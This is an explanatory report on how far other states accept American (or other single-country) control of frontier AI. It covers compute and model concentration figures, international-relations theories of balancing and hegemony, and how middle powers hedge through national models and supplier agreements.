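# Whether other states accept one company's or one country's control of frontier AI

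## What does it mean to accept another country's control of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago may not be there now. In 2026 these systems are large models that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series are the best known. Only a few companies, most of them American, can afford to build such systems. Businesses and governments elsewhere use them over the internet, on terms that the company sets and that the American government can change.

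A state accepts another's control of frontier AI when it chooses to live with it, either because it has agreed to the arrangement or because it has no better option. This definition deliberately includes a government that resents the arrangement and would leave if it could. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain why such grudging acceptance may be common. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes itself to data theft, service restrictions and worse terms of trade, which they call dependency. A state that holds back risks falling behind economically and militarily, which they call weakness. They argue for a jointly built alternative, so they have a motive to make both options look bad, but few governments would dispute that refusing has drawbacks.

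### What there is to control

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without permission. Most leading American companies therefore keep their weights secret. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. The maker of such an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, but it can attach a licence. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses. This matters to a defence ministry even if Meta has no technical means of preventing such use.

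The second thing is computing power, or compute. Training a frontier model and serving it to millions of users both take very large numbers of specialised chips. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would do the same work. Control over chips extends well beyond the controlling country's borders. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts that cluster as still exposed to American jurisdiction.

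The company also controls access to a closed model. Users send requests to its servers, and it can answer them, charge more for them, slow them down or refuse them. It can also reserve its strongest model for chosen customers. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), in 2026 Anthropic extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, while everyone else had to wait.

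The last is law, which works through the other three. Its main instrument is export control, a legal power to forbid or license the supply of goods, technology or services to foreigners. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration extended American export controls to the unpublished weights of advanced models trained on US-controlled hardware. The Trump administration chose not to enforce these model controls but kept the power to write new ones.

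### Provider and host state

Two parties have these means of control. The provider is the company that builds a frontier system and decides who may use it. The host state has legal authority and physical power over the provider, its staff and its main computers.

Companies are often in several countries, so defining the host state as "the country where the company is" can be ambiguous. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the territory where a firm has its headquarters from the territory where it produces. They record nine positions in the AI supply chain for firms with headquarters in Switzerland, but only one for activity on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they record one position through its firms and four on its territory. They stress that neither link establishes government control by itself. The ambiguity hardly arises for the leading American providers,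 because their headquarters, most of their staff and most of their computers are under one government.

That government can override the provider quickly. The US Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular product now needs an export licence. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says such a letter can cover remote use from abroad as well as the shipping of weights and, under the "deemed export" doctrine, foreign nationals inside the United States. The US government used these powers against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended two models for every user until the government relented.

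Providers also have some power to act against their own government's wishes. A company can refuse to serve a country that its government would like it to serve. It can also publish its model weights, and no later order can recall the copies. But in an open conflict the host state can usually stop a service that the company wants to offer, because the state has police and the company depends on staff and data centres there. A foreign customer therefore needs permission from both the company and its government, and a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic secures only the company's.

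### Degrees of acceptance

A state can agree to another country's control of frontier AI, acquiesce to it, hedge against it or openly resist it. Governments rarely announce which they have chosen, so the evidence has to come from what they sign and pay for.

A state agrees when it takes on commitments within the arrangement and expects something in return. Evidence of agreement includes treaties, joint declarations and long contracts for public services. The clearest current case is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Signatures are imperfect evidence of agreement, however. France at first opposed the EU's entry, and Kazakhstan signed but also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched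 in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, but the decision to draft it suggests that officials did not assume signatories would remain loyal.

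A state acquiesces when it uses the foreign systems but makes no commitments and builds no systems of its own. The main visible sign is ordinary commercial purchases, perhaps with complaints that don't change spending. This degree of acceptance is the hardest to document because most of the evidence is what the state has not done. The line between acquiescence and agreement is also unclear. Brookings describes alignment with a framework convened in Washington as the default for middle powers that have not built one themselves, and a state that signs by default has consented to little.

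A state that hedges keeps using the dominant supplier but pays to keep alternatives open, and this spending makes hedging easier to see. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. Noetra has drawn investment from 44 companies and organisations, and South Korea subsidises a competition among domestic consortia to build national models. This spending is far less than the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026, but it doesn't have to match that if the aim is a usable fallback and some bargaining power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "hedging" more narrowly, to mean mixing AI from different countries, and lists it beside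 specialising in one part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other states and aligning with a superpower. In the wider sense used here, specialising and sharing sovereignty are also hedges when a state pays for them in order to have a way out.

Open resistance means refusing the other side's control and trying to escape or break it. It ranges from banning the dominant supplier's products and founding rival institutions, through evading export controls, to stealing weights or sabotaging data centres. Evasion already happens on a large scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates, in reports collected in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Smuggling by firms is weaker evidence of a government's policy than its budget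 would be. A state can also resist control while depending heavily on the other side. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that American-designed chips will supply about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, as the Russian trade publication ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

A state's purchases alone don't show where it falls on this scale, because a contented ally, a resigned customer and a hedging state all buy the same subscriptions. A government may also take different positions in the same year, such as agreeing on minerals, hedging on models and acquiescing on cloud services.

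### Four kinds of state

How much choice a state has depends on what it can do without the host and what the host needs from it.

Allies rely on the host state for their defence, which gives them a claim on its goodwill but also lets it threaten to withdraw that protection. Brookings expects that Washington might use security relationships to discourage allies from joining an independent AI effort.

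A middle power has real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match American or Chinese AI development alone. Many allies are also middle powers, including Japan, while India is a middle power with no American defence treaty. The distinction still matters for Japan, because its alliance bears on whether a defence promise makes dependence tolerable, and its resources on whether it can afford its own models. Among middle powers, Winter-Levy distinguishes those embedded in the frontier supply chain from those merely exposed to the effects of AI. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, chip materials and high-bandwidth memory that American companies cannot easily replace, so cutting them off would also do the United States some harm.

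A rival great power, at present only China, can build systems near the frontier by itself and has the military means to threaten the leader. It does not need to ask for access, but it worries about what the leader might do with the lead.

States with little bargaining power sell nothing that the host urgently needs and buy too little for the loss of their business to matter to a provider, so they choose among what others offer. For them, a cheap open-weight model may be the only alternative to subscribing to a foreign service.

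### How concentrated control is in late 2026

The best current figures for compute by country come from customs records. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips made in China. The concentration is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, states that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of compute is lower because many of those chips are weaker models.

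Some sources still cite a different pair of figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, as Abecassis and colleagues did in November 2025. These come from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI that covered only large clusters of AI chips, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show a Chinese decline. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who worked with Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese values as lower bounds because so little information about Chinese computing centres is public. The compute located in China also differs from the compute that Chinese customers can use. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which about 1 million are in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely.

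The United States also depends on a foreign company for AI chips. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The pattern is similar for models, though China has a stronger presence. South Korea's science ministry, drawing on Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. A model can be on that list without being at the frontier. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the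 two. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, but Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones.

So several American companies hold the lead, and they compete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025:

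| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's median is about 28% of the five developers' total, but its range overlaps so much with Google's that nobody can be sure which was larger. The competitors also depend on one another, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Even so, a customer who falls out with one provider can go to another. There would be a single provider only if one company pulled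 far ahead or governments merged the developers into one project, as some proposals recommend. A single host state is much closer to the current situation, because a foreign ministry that switches from Claude to GPT is still subject to the same export law.

What refusing that law would cost depends on the distance between the best closed models and the best that anyone can download. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Estimates of the lag vary with the yardstick:

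- On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January, on an index that combines many tests.
- For cyber tasks, the ones that most worry security agencies, it was six to seven months in October, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- On 3 December 2026 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

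The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that poor hosting of open models by outside companies may have inflated the gap on the private ones. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could widen to nine months as the United States closes chip-rental loopholes and American companies make their models harder to copy. Raschka's later figure for Kimi does not yet support this forecast.

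A lag of three to seven months is tolerable for translating documents or running a tax office, but much less so for defending a power grid against an attacker who has the newest model. In Raschka's comparison, the open-weight model closest to the frontier is Chinese. A state that wanted to leave its American providers while losing the least capability would therefore run a Chinese model on its own computers, where its maker could not recall it.

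## When do states tolerate a dominant power?

Scholars of international relations disagree about when governments tolerate a much stronger state. The debate sharpened after 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States had no equal, yet other large states did not combine against it. *America Unrivaled*, a volume edited by Ikenberry (2002), presents several competing explanations. These theories dealt with armies, currencies and alliances, so any prediction about frontier AI extends them to a case they were not written to explain.

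### Balancing against power or against threat

Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of structural realism, thought that states tolerate a dominant power only for a time. He started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them from one another, which means a government can't be sure that a friendly state will stay friendly. He argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a dominant state worries others even when it shows restraint, because they can't count on the restraint lasting. They respond by building up their own strength or forming alliances, which realists call balancing.

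He also thought that a dominant power is less dependable when it is safe. During the Cold War, allies could rely on American protection because the Soviet threat was constant and protecting them served American security. Without such a threat, the United States could act on domestic politics or whim.

If Waltz was right, allies as well as rivals will invest in their own AI, however well Washington treats them. The European gigafactories, Japan's Noetra and South Korea's subsidised consortia all fit this prediction. They don't prove much, though, because Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when a balance would return, which makes it hard to refute. The best evidence against it would be several countries letting their AI programmes lapse for a decade while the American lead grew, even though they had the money and engineers to build frontier systems. Even then, Waltz could have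 replied that those countries lacked the organisation and collective will to compete, as he thought the European Union did despite having the population, resources and technology of a great power.

A theory based on power alone has trouble explaining why Western Europe and Japan sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against whichever state threatens them most. He judged threat by a state's total resources, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions look. For AI, nearness matters much less, because a provider in California can refuse a customer in Nairobi as easily as one in Toronto, and intentions matter more. If Walt is right, we should expect a government to spend more on alternatives after a hostile act than after the release of an impressive new model. Evidence that governments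 hedged more after every American advance, regardless of American conduct, would count against his theory.

The timing of Europe's AI spending doesn't show whether Walt's theory or Waltz's explains it better. The European Commission invited bids for its gigafactories a month after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but it had announced the scheme in February 2025. *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026) argued in January 2026 that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. A government alarmed by those threats had reasons to rely less on the United States in general, so its AI budget can't show how much AI in particular worried it. A friendlier administration would be a better test, because Walt's theory implies that hedging would then fall, while Waltz's implies that it would continue.

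States can also join the stronger side, which theorists call bandwagoning. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argued that they often do so for gain rather than out of fear. Pax Silica looks at least partly like this, since its members can hope for better access to chips and models. Schweller also wrote that if balancing is the normal tendency, a dominant state can safely limit its commitments, because other states will resist an aggressor without much encouragement. If bandwagoning is normal, one small defection can set off many more. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative" initiatives makes more sense on the bandwagoning view, because if balancing is the better description, such letters drive away the countries they are meant to keep.

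Layne's term "leash-slipping" fits better than either of these terms when an ally builds a national model while still subscribing to American models and hosting American troops. It describes allies that build up their own strength to gain independence, not because they fear an attack. Japan and South Korea fit this description well. A defence ministry can therefore trust the United States with its security and still want a model that Washington can't switch off.

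### When the lead is too large to challenge

Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance had created a durable and peaceful unipolar system, one with a single great power, and that the main danger to it was an American failure to stay involved abroad. The American lead was too large for any state to offset without unbearable sacrifice. Two oceans also made American power less alarming to other large states than a strong neighbour would be. The great coalitions of the past had formed against land powers surrounded by neighbours, such as Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany. A coalition could in theory match the United States, but allies pool their strength badly and each prefers to leave the burden to others.

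Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, pointed out that the gap between the United States and other powers had widened during the 1990s, as Russia declined and Japan stagnated. Waltz treated the dispute as one about timing, since he too expected a balance of power to return slowly. The two views are therefore hard to distinguish using only a few years of evidence.

Wohlforth's argument implies that a larger American lead in AI should produce less resistance. The American share of new compute is rising and, as he would expect, no middle power is trying to match American spending. Many are still paying for a fallback, and whether this counts against his theory depends on how balancing is defined. A project to equal the American frontier would qualify, but a national model that keeps the tax office running during a dispute is insurance, which the theory barely covers.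 Strong evidence against the theory would be a group of middle powers paying for a frontier-scale project while the American lead was still growing.

Wohlforth's argument also relies on dominance being hard to copy. A navy takes decades to build, but a state can download an open-weight model and get most of the previous generation's capability without balancing against anyone. The American lead in compute is much more like the military lead he described than the lead in models is. His argument therefore applies much better to states that want to run the newest model for millions of users than to states that only want a good model.

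China fits the theory least well, because its government has the resources to keep challenging the American lead. Toft (2025) thinks the international system is probably moving away from American unipolarity, although scholars still dispute this. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* challenges Wohlforth's claim about peace, arguing that a unipolar system produces conflicts, especially between the dominant state and weaker states that have no other great power to protect them. Similarly, a large American lead in AI might persuade middle powers not to compete but still leave Washington in frequent disputes with small countries that refuse its terms.

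### What the leader gives in return

Weaker states may also accept a leader because it does something useful for them. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic case in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, a leader keeps its market open to goods that others can't sell, lends when private lenders stop and supplies cash in a panic. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin added that leaders tend to decline. The dominant state gains from the order it maintains, but the cost of maintaining it grows while technology spreads to competitors, until the leader can no longer pay for all its commitments. Scholars call this family of arguments hegemonic stability theory, where a hegemon is a state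 strong enough to set the rules for others.

The theory rests on public goods, which are available to everyone and aren't used up when one person uses them. Access to a closed model is not a public good, since the provider can refuse it to individual customers. Anthropic's extension of Mythos to partner countries was a club good, available only to members. Published safety research, free warnings about software flaws that a frontier model has found, and open weights are closer to public goods. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, so by Kindleberger's standard China does more of a leader's work in AI than its share of compute would suggest. By publishing them, it also gives up the leverage of being able to withdraw a service.

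Kindleberger's reasoning suggests that a dominant power wins or loses acceptance during crises. Suppose an attacker used AI to break into hospitals' computer systems on several continents. If the United States gave its best defensive system to every affected country, including those with nothing to offer in return, many would have a reason to prefer its leadership. If it helped only its partners, other countries would learn that they need their own defenses. The theory would look wrong if states stayed loyal to a dominant power that gave them no help through several such crises, or left one that had helped them generously.

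Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a state strong enough to supply order is also strong enough to make others pay for it, so its dominance may benefit nobody else. He also argued that a small group of states can supply public goods together. If so, middle powers could maintain an open model among themselves without a hegemon. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, ask whether a sole great power continues to supply such goods.

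John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can make its power acceptable by limiting what it may do. In *After Victory* (2001), he writes that a state that has just won a major war and expects its advantage to shrink can either exploit that advantage while it lasts or accept institutions that restrain it, so that others will keep supporting the order when it is weaker. Weaker states gain some protection against both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. For frontier AI, it might mean giving allies notice before suspending their access, a right of appeal or a vote on the rules. If Ikenberry is right, allies with such rights should hedge less than equally dependent allies without them.

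Waltz thought that institutions last only as long as they suit the states that created them. His example was Bretton Woods, the postwar monetary system in which the dollar had a fixed value in gold. President Nixon abandoned it in 1971, when it stopped serving American interests. American export controls on model weights have shown a milder form of the same weakness. One administration wrote them, the next left them unenforced, and no allied government had a vote on either decision. But America's main allies remained its allies after 1971, so a host can evidently break an important promise without losing everyone's acceptance, at least while its allies still need it for something else.

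Weaker states have sometimes asked a stronger one to lead. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argued in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) that Western European governments after 1945 pressed the United States to lend them money, promise to defend them and station troops in their countries. They did so partly because they feared the Soviet Union and partly because they distrusted their neighbours. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." A Polish or Dutch government might feel the same about depending on a French AI company, in which case joint European projects will stall over who leads them.

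If Lundestad is right, governments will lobby for American data centres and for places on lists such as the one for Mythos. It would be evidence against his argument if governments chose a neighbour's system when they could have had American access on good terms. The motive also varies by region, because a government that doesn't fear China has less reason to invite the United States in. Invitations are also hard to identify from the signatures on Pax Silica, because we can't tell from them who asked first, and a government that signed under pressure has every reason to say that signing was its own idea.

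### Control of a network hub

These theories largely leave out a state's position in the networks that others use. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to penalize foreign companies that traded there, including those with no American presence. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Companies still took the threat seriously, largely because the United States was so important to the world's financial network. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) uses this episode to introduce a general theory of the power that comes from a state's position in a network. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining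 advantage over others.

Networks of trade and communication tend to concentrate around a few hubs. New users join the service that already has the most users, large operators have lower costs, and anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too. Businesses create these hubs for their own reasons, and governments later discover that they can use them. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can watch every inmate. It can also restrict or deny others' access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

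SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to instruct one another to make payments, is an example of how a hub grows. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank developed its own messaging system. European banks and its American competitors feared depending on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels, outside the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had avoided depending on one company, but they all came to depend on SWIFT. A jointly owned AI provider could become a hub in the same way, and its members would then have to worry about which government could give it orders.

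Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use a hub, as well as the hub on its territory, and that this explains why American power differed between finance and the internet. The United States could both monitor others and exclude them through SWIFT, but only with European agreement, because the company was in Belgium. It could monitor the internet without asking its allies, since so much traffic passed through American companies and cables, but it could not exclude other countries from it, because no American institution had the authority to order that.

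Frontier AI in 2026 gives the United States a stronger position than either the internet or SWIFT, the Belgium-based bank messaging network. Export-control law lets Washington cut off other countries' access, a power it lacked over the internet in 2019, and it doesn't need Belgium's consent to do so. Washington may also be able to monitor foreign users, because their requests arrive on the providers' servers, often with confidential documents attached. How much an American agency can read depends on surveillance law and on what the provider keeps, but a foreign ministry has little means of checking.

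AI providers are less obviously hubs. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no common network. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a ministry can leave ChatGPT for Claude without persuading anyone else to move. The theory applies to AI providers only because the competing ones are based in the same country. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is a clearer case of a hub. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the chokepoint in models but still faces the one in chips.

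Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye doubt that this kind of power lasts. They argue that dependence usually runs in both directions, that networks have several hubs, and that inequalities shrink as others fill the gaps. The Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips that American companies need are good evidence for this view. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more unequal over time, and that users find it very hard to leave in the short to medium term. They don't deny that coercion encourages people to look for a way around it, and mention that Germany tried to develop wireless communication because Britain controlled the undersea telegraph cables.

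If the targets of a cut-off could evade it within months at little cost, that would count against their theory. China has smuggled and rented American-designed chips, which is partial evidence against the theory. But Chinese customers have had to pay extra to get chips this way, and China's share of world compute remains small.

### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

Some states may refuse a host's terms even if those terms would leave every state better off than a conflict, because they don't believe the host will keep to them once it is stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave this commitment problem its standard form. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer. They may fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff, or because neither can bind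 itself to honour the deal later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause the second kind of failure.

In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Both care less about the future than the present and count each year at 0.9 of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. One state is in decline and would win a fight with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 from next year on. The winner takes the prize for good, and the declining state loses 1.5 by fighting, whether or not it wins.

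- If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1.5 = 3.5.
- If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year a fight would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would not fight, and the rising state could leave it nothing. Peace is therefore worth 1.

The declining state fights, although both sides could do better with a peaceful deal. The later years are worth 9 in present terms. If the declining state received a share *s* of them, peace would be as good for it as war when 1 + 9*s* = 3.5, which gives a share of about 28%. The rising state would keep 6.5. If it also lost 1.5 by fighting, a war now would bring it only 3.5, so it would gladly promise the 28%, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

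Powell allows for the possibility that the rising state also wants to avoid a war next year and might concede something to prevent it. If the rising state would also lose 1.5 by fighting, a war next year would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5 to it, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. That leaves at most 2.5 for the declining state, or 2.25 in this year's terms. With this year's prize, peace is worth 3.25 to the declining state, still less than the 3.5 it would get from fighting now.

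Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what peace saves. Let *M* be what a state can secure by fighting, *B* the total value of the prize and δ the discount factor. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*(rising, next year) − *M*(rising, now) > *B* − [*M*(rising, now) + *M*(declining, now)].

In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 7.5 − 3.5 = 3.25 and the right side is 10 − 7 = 3. The margin is narrow, and modest changes to the assumptions are enough to reverse the result:

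| Assumption | Value of fighting now | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 | 1 |
| Fighting costs both sides 1.5, and the rising state offers all it credibly can | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| The same, but fighting costs each side 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.43 |
| Original example, but the declining state keeps a 0.43 chance of winning later | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Original example, but a discount factor of 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

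The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in six equal yearly steps, the rising state could make enough concessions each year to avoid war. For war to result, victory must also be permanent, promises must be unenforceable, and the declining state must have a real chance of winning now. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on these conditions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state on the verge of building artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion depends on a sudden and lasting jump in power, so it would be considerably weaker if progress were slower or rivals caught up in six months.

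For an ally or a middle power, "fighting" would usually mean using its leverage while it still has some, for example by withholding chip-making equipment or moving its public services to another supplier, rather than going to war. A government that expects AI to make its exports replaceable has a motive to bargain hard now. Nobody has good estimates of how likely this is to succeed or how much a country would lose by trying, and the example's 0.5 chance of success is probably too high for most countries. The model predicts that a state with no leverage to lose will not resist, because the expected value of fighting is already negative.

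Powell identifies another pressure that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If guarding against a threat costs enough every year, a state may prefer to pay once to remove it. Hedging in AI has a recurring cost because a national model that was adequate in January may be well behind by December. A government that tires of paying could make a serious bid for independence, or it could cancel the programme and accept dependence, which is cheaper in the short run.

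Concessions can shift power. The Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 were valuable partly because whoever held them would be stronger in the next dispute. Fearon found that states need not fight early over such things if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The stronger side can ask for a little at a time, and at every step the weaker side does no better by fighting than by giving way. In Powell's version of the model, fighting breaks out only if a single concession shifts the odds sharply, by about 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A middle power that gave up its computing centres and engineers a few at a time could therefore become wholly dependent without ever reaching a year when breaking away was worthwhile.

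## Why do allies and middle powers depend on foreign AI, and how do they hedge?

Most governments have no frontier AI industry, so they start out dependent on foreign AI and then decide how much to spend on reducing that dependence. Analysts who advise them mostly agree that no middle power can build a frontier system alone, but they disagree about whether these countries should bargain for better terms, build something together or make themselves too useful to cut off.

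### Why most states import

In a November 2025 blueprint for joint development, Abecassis and colleagues project that training a leading model will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster used to train it will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. They got these figures by extending past growth rates, and the training costs exclude salaries. Anthropic's chief executive, cited in the same blueprint, expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, so the projections could be far too low.

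A large European treasury could pay for one such run, but a developer needs many experiments and failed attempts for each success, and then has to start on the next model. American companies pay for this from sales and from investors, who put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025, according to the Stanford figures that Brookings cites. A government would have to use tax money until its model had customers. Training also costs the same whether ten million or a billion people use the model, which puts small countries at a disadvantage.

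Chips are also scarce outside the United States. In October 2025, the computing clusters in Epoch AI's database totaled 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The database is incomplete, but missing entries are unlikely to explain a gap of almost fourteen to one. Electricity is another constraint. Chatham House says the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, and that energy could be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States.

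Building all this takes years. Brookings expects the first European gigafactories to open around mid-2028, and Japan's Noetra plans its first major model for about the same time. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that the most ambitious middle-power projects promise to match the capacity America had a year earlier. Matan Chorev of the research institute RAND argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the necessary combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy.

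A state could avoid these drawbacks by making do with weaker systems, but Leicht thinks this would be a serious mistake. Companies with inferior AI could lose customers to foreign rivals, much as a trading firm can lose money by being microseconds slow. Tax offices and courts could struggle to process a flood of AI-written filings. Attackers would be using stolen or near-frontier models, so a country defending itself with weaker ones would be at a disadvantage.

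His economic argument is the most doubtful of these, because many businesses don't compete on such thin margins. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argued in May 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already good enough for most business tasks. DeepSeek's V4 models cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7, although an American government evaluator put them about eight months behind the frontier. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, Chinese models' share of use rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than a typical bank or ministry does, so these figures overstate how far the wider market has moved.

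Security is a stronger argument for needing the newest models rather than cheaper ones from the previous generation. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to about fifty organisations in April 2026 because the model was good at finding software flaws, Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments company. A minister in Singapore told parliament not to assume that the country would always get early access to frontier models.

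A country therefore needs to know which of its uses of AI require frontier models. Few have worked this out, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop. A government that hasn't can easily spend too much on a national chatbot and too little on protecting its power grid.

### Negotiating the terms of dependence

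Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI on better terms. They now mostly use personal subscriptions, open-weight models and APIs (which let a customer's software send requests to a provider's model). With subscriptions and APIs, young companies set the terms and often change their prices and products. Leicht proposes that governments sign long-term agreements with several major developers. The agreements would cover direct supply to the government and set guarantees for private companies' contracts. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a companion report he worked on with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, covers how Washington could promote such exports.

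He suggests a different protection for each way in which a supplier might misbehave:

- If it raises prices or offers a worse model, the customer should be able to switch. This requires software that works with several providers' models and data centres that don't tie the country to one of them.
- If it rations computing power, as oil exporters restrict output, the customer should already be buying from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own territory. Nobody can stockpile AI services as they stockpile oil.
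- If it cuts the customer off, the country needs secure domestic computers for national security work and a weaker developer in a friendly country to fall back on. European allies could share the French company Mistral for this purpose.

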